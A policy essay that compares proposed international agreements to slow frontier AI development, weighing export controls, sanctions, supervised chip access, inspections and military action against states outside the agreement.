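Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether supply states would do what the two great powers told them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but speaks only for himself here, thinks they would. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes the relevant chip companies and factories as belonging to the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes".

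Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment only after months of delay, which suggests they act more independently of it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both as unwilling participants that still resist parts of those rules. A plan that relies on them should treat them as members whose agreement is required.

Alexander also thinks including other countries isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. Alexander wrote this before Motif finished its model and Mistral released Large 4. The claim may still hold for a few years if the two powers control every new chip, but Motif and Mistral have already shown they can train large models.

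People disagree about how much hidden chips matter, and the answer depends on what the agreement forbids. Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, so the missing 1.5% would be about 30,000. Those chips would need almost three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but would pass the draft treaty's limit in a day. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a secret project on this scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project succeeds below 10%.

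Much of the remaining difference between the proposals comes from how long each is meant to last. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Plan A is therefore meant to be completed within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last as long as the safety problem remains unsolved, which gives many more countries time to become capable of building frontier AI.

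Plan A would also deliberately increase the number of capable countries, to prevent a monopoly. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI companies should publish how they train their models and that other countries should be able to catch up with the frontier. By the time of the planned pause in the mid-2030s, companies in several countries would have reached the ceiling, and all of those countries would have to observe the pause. The draft treaty avoids this spread of capability by banning the research, a ban that requires the cooperation of countries with researchers but few chips.

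The last difference is how much risk each group will accept. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A goes ahead, and prefers it because the alternatives look worse. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who accepts a 15% risk has little reason to confront a country outside the agreement that adds one percentage point to it. Better data on chips and developers could settle the groups' factual disagreements, but not their disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

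### Access to supervised computing

The gentlest way to deal with countries outside the agreement is to offer them benefits for joining. The usual model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* explains that the NPT offers countries without nuclear weapons the use of nuclear power as compensation. Under the draft treaty, members could buy AI chips and use them under inspection. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also offer members access to the coalition's clusters, and give poorer countries technical and financial help.

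Participants need spare chips for this, and inspectors who can tell whether a cluster is running a model or training one. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Scher and colleagues think chips that can reliably report their own use are two to five years away. Until then, the chips would have to be kept off unless inspectors stayed on site.

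The offer is weaker than it looks, because the draft still lets outsiders rent supervised chips in member states and so get much of the benefit without joining. The coalition could end these rentals, but then it could no longer monitor what those customers do with computers.

Supervised access also does not satisfy a government that wants independence. France and South Korea build models partly because they fear losing access to foreign ones, and access to a cluster that Washington and Beijing can switch off does not remove that fear.

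The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a bargain of this kind, has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly did too. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Four failures in half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one would be too many for superintelligence.

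The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025, would have similarly given countries different levels of access to AI chips. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule aimed to keep a middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it defined as 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies in those countries could have imported more chips if they met strict security standards and cut their supply-chain ties with China. Nobody knows whether those countries would have accepted being kept behind the frontier.

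### Import bans and sanctions

The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes that members ban imports of AI services developed in non-member states. Customs officers can't stop these services at a border, so members would have to find out where each one was developed and block it online. The members' combined market would also have to be too valuable for non-members to give up.

A ban would hurt companies that depend on exports. It would do little to stop a state-funded project such as South Korea's, and nothing to stop a secret one, which has no customers. Its main use is inside the coalition, where companies that follow the rules have less reason to lobby against them if they don't have to compete with cheaper rivals that break them.

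Sanctions on a country's whole economy are stronger, but both the United States and China would need to impose them, since a state that loses one market can turn to the other. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects pressure to work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with at least one of the two.

North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, while Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, after years of pressure. A country outside the agreement with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run within a year, before sanctions began to hurt. Sanctions are therefore more useful as a threat against a country that is still deciding whether to build a cluster.

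The draft treaty lists an appeal to the UN Security Council among the early steps. France, Britain and Russia can veto any resolution there, including one against themselves, and France is one of the third countries most likely to reach the frontier.

A coalition without China would also have to expect retaliation. The Jerusalem Post describes how China used its near-monopolies over critical minerals in response to American tariffs in 2025. Manufacturers can adapt to such shortages, as they did earlier with germanium and rare earths, but governments may still hesitate to risk causing them.

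### Refusing to sell chips

Export denial can work without the consent of a country outside the agreement, but it requires every supplier at one chokepoint in the supply chain to refuse to sell, and a way to track finished chips after the first sale. Belfield thinks a useful chip registry could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts far more than AI chips. Members would need permission to sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, or the machines to make such chips. These chips go into phones, cars and household appliances, so much of an outsider's industry could run short of parts. That would make staying out very expensive, but sellers would also lose a great deal of trade, and some would surely ask for exceptions.

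Sales of chip-making machines, even between two members, would also need approval from both the United States and China. This rule is meant to stop a country from joining, building a chip industry and then leaving. It would also let China block ASML's deliveries to Taiwan and let the United States keep blocking deliveries to China. Neither government is likely to accept the other's veto without hard bargaining.

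Refusing to export chips to a country fails when the country already has them or smugglers can bring them in. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the United States extended its controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. According to the paper, the next controls were likely to push the trade towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. The American rule of November 2026 added four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. A list of forbidden destinations will always lag somewhat behind changes in smuggling routes, which is a good reason to treat all outsiders alike, as the draft does.

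### Rules that follow citizens abroad

A country without chips can still attract researchers. The draft treaty would bar member governments from assisting banned research, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team would extend that ban to member countries' citizens abroad.

Participating countries would need laws that apply outside their territory and a way to enforce them. The United States has had such a law since October 2022, when it restricted Americans' work in advanced Chinese chip factories. According to the Cairo Review, Japan and the Netherlands still resist American demands for controls on their own people. Those demands cover work for only one rival, so a worldwide ban might be even harder to pass.

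Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common view that a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive training run. The most important people are easier to monitor because there are so few of them. But if only 1% of the 5,000 moved to a country outside the agreement, that country would gain 50 experienced researchers, which is more than the number of developers at Motif.

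A country outside the agreement would not extradite people it had recruited, least of all its own citizens. Paying researchers may work better than threatening them with arrest. The draft cites as a model an international centre that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. Governments could make AI researchers a similar offer, but they would have to match much higher salaries.

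### Disrupting a forbidden project

If everything else fails, the draft lets any member take "protective actions" against a country that is developing superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and air strikes on data centres. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the danger has passed. It doesn't need permission beforehand, but the United States and China would review the action afterwards.

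To act against a forbidden project, participants need to know where it is, be able to reach it, and be confident that the other great power will not defend it. A joint coalition of the United States and China helps with the last of these, because a country friendly to either power could no longer count on that power's protection if it had a forbidden project.

The draft cites Iran as a precedent. The Stuxnet cyberweapon destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran still had a nuclear programme at that point, so the sabotage had delayed it without ending it. A large data centre is probably an easier target than a uranium plant under a mountain, but its owners could copy the models and methods elsewhere before an attack.

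The danger of war is the strongest objection to this tool. France, Britain, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in any of them could itself cause a catastrophe. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but the country under attack would have made no such promise. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one.

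Mistakes are also likely, because from outside, a data centre that trains a forbidden model can look much like one that runs permitted ones. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A government that expects an attack might also hurry to finish its model before the attack comes. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that other countries might then doubt that they could stop that government, abandon the agreement and join the race.

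Some strategists would rely on pressure without any agreement. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, bases its policy recommendations on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. Under this approach, the United States would not have to negotiate which countries to include, but it would keep competing at the frontier, so frontier development would not slow down.

### Monitoring costs and secret work through outsiders

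Members have to spend money even on harmless countries outside the agreement, to check that they stay harmless. Suppose 50 countries matter, each outsider costs the same to watch, and members split the cost equally. With ten members, each pays for watching four outsiders. With 40, each pays a quarter of the cost of watching one, which is one-sixteenth as much. Every government therefore has a reason to wait for others to join.

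Scher and colleagues would charge the regular budget to the United States and China, which removes most of this problem for small states. The two powers could afford it. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre. But those figures are for data centres whose owners let inspectors in, and don't cover the satellites and spies needed to watch countries that refuse.

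Inspections also burden the people inspected. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip controls with the regulation of drug factories, which most people never notice. The comparison is fair for Plan A, which focuses on chip factories and large data centres. It fits the draft treaty less well, because officials would also search for clusters the size of two or three servers and interview researchers about their work.

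A member might also work secretly through an outsider, by sending researchers and money to a friendly country that had not signed and denying all knowledge of the result. The draft makes each government responsible for its share of such a project, even if the company is in one country, the engineer in another and the chips in a third. But the draft gives inspectors no right to enter countries that have not signed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team fears that suspicion of such arrangements alone could destroy trust among members.

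A government could even sign in bad faith. One reader of the AI Futures Project's account objected that China would gain from joining Plan A and cheating, because American companies would slow down whether or not the secret project succeeded. The United States would have the same incentive to cheat. A low chance of success deters a government from cheating only if being caught would hurt it.

### Two powers policing the rest

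Under the draft treaty, the United States and China approve medium-sized training runs in every member state. They can also amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. Other governments may send recommendations and, if the two invite them, take part in discussions.

The two powers are much better protected from inspection, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both. Either can therefore block one on its own territory or on that of a friendly country. They would have to rely on their intelligence services to catch each other breaking the rules. A country such as India would be agreeing to rules that the two powers wrote and could avoid.

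Belfield acknowledges that the NPT has drawn criticism for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might object to his proposed agreement on the same grounds. Plan A gives other countries more of the benefits but hardly any votes, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no actual procedure for making decisions.

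One remedy is to give more countries a seat on the council, which the draft allows, but each new member could veto inspections. If each member would approve a justified inspection 90% of the time, independently of the others, a council of two would approve 81% of justified inspections, a council of five 59% and a council of ten 35%. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections it has voted against.

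Taiwan would have to take part in a slowdown agreement without signing it. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

### Who has to join

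When a country joins, inspectors can enter it, but under the draft treaty it can also buy chips. Whether to include a country or contain it therefore depends on what it already has.

| What the state has | What others can do without its consent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Many AI chips under its own control | Deny it new chips, which comes too late | Include |
| A chokepoint in chip production | Very little if it sells to outsiders | Include |
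| Skilled researchers but few chips | Deny it chips, though its discoveries can still spread | Include if the agreement restricts research |
| None of these | Deny it chips | Contain, or include without large clusters |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team also thinks the states that must join are those with very large numbers of chips. Its case for including the rest is weaker, because a reluctant member can be more dangerous than an outsider. A member with 80,000 H100-equivalents that expelled its inspectors could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours, while an outsider with no chips would first have to obtain them.

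The draft tries to deal with this by making it hard to leave. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or destroy its large clusters and chip-making machines. Finke's proposal requires four months' notice and has no such condition. North Korea's exit from the NPT suggests that a determined government would keep the equipment. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but did not include them in the draft.

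Most countries have no large clusters, no chokepoint and few frontier researchers. They could join, help detect smuggling and use supervised chips in another member's data centre, so a country that later left would take no chips with it.
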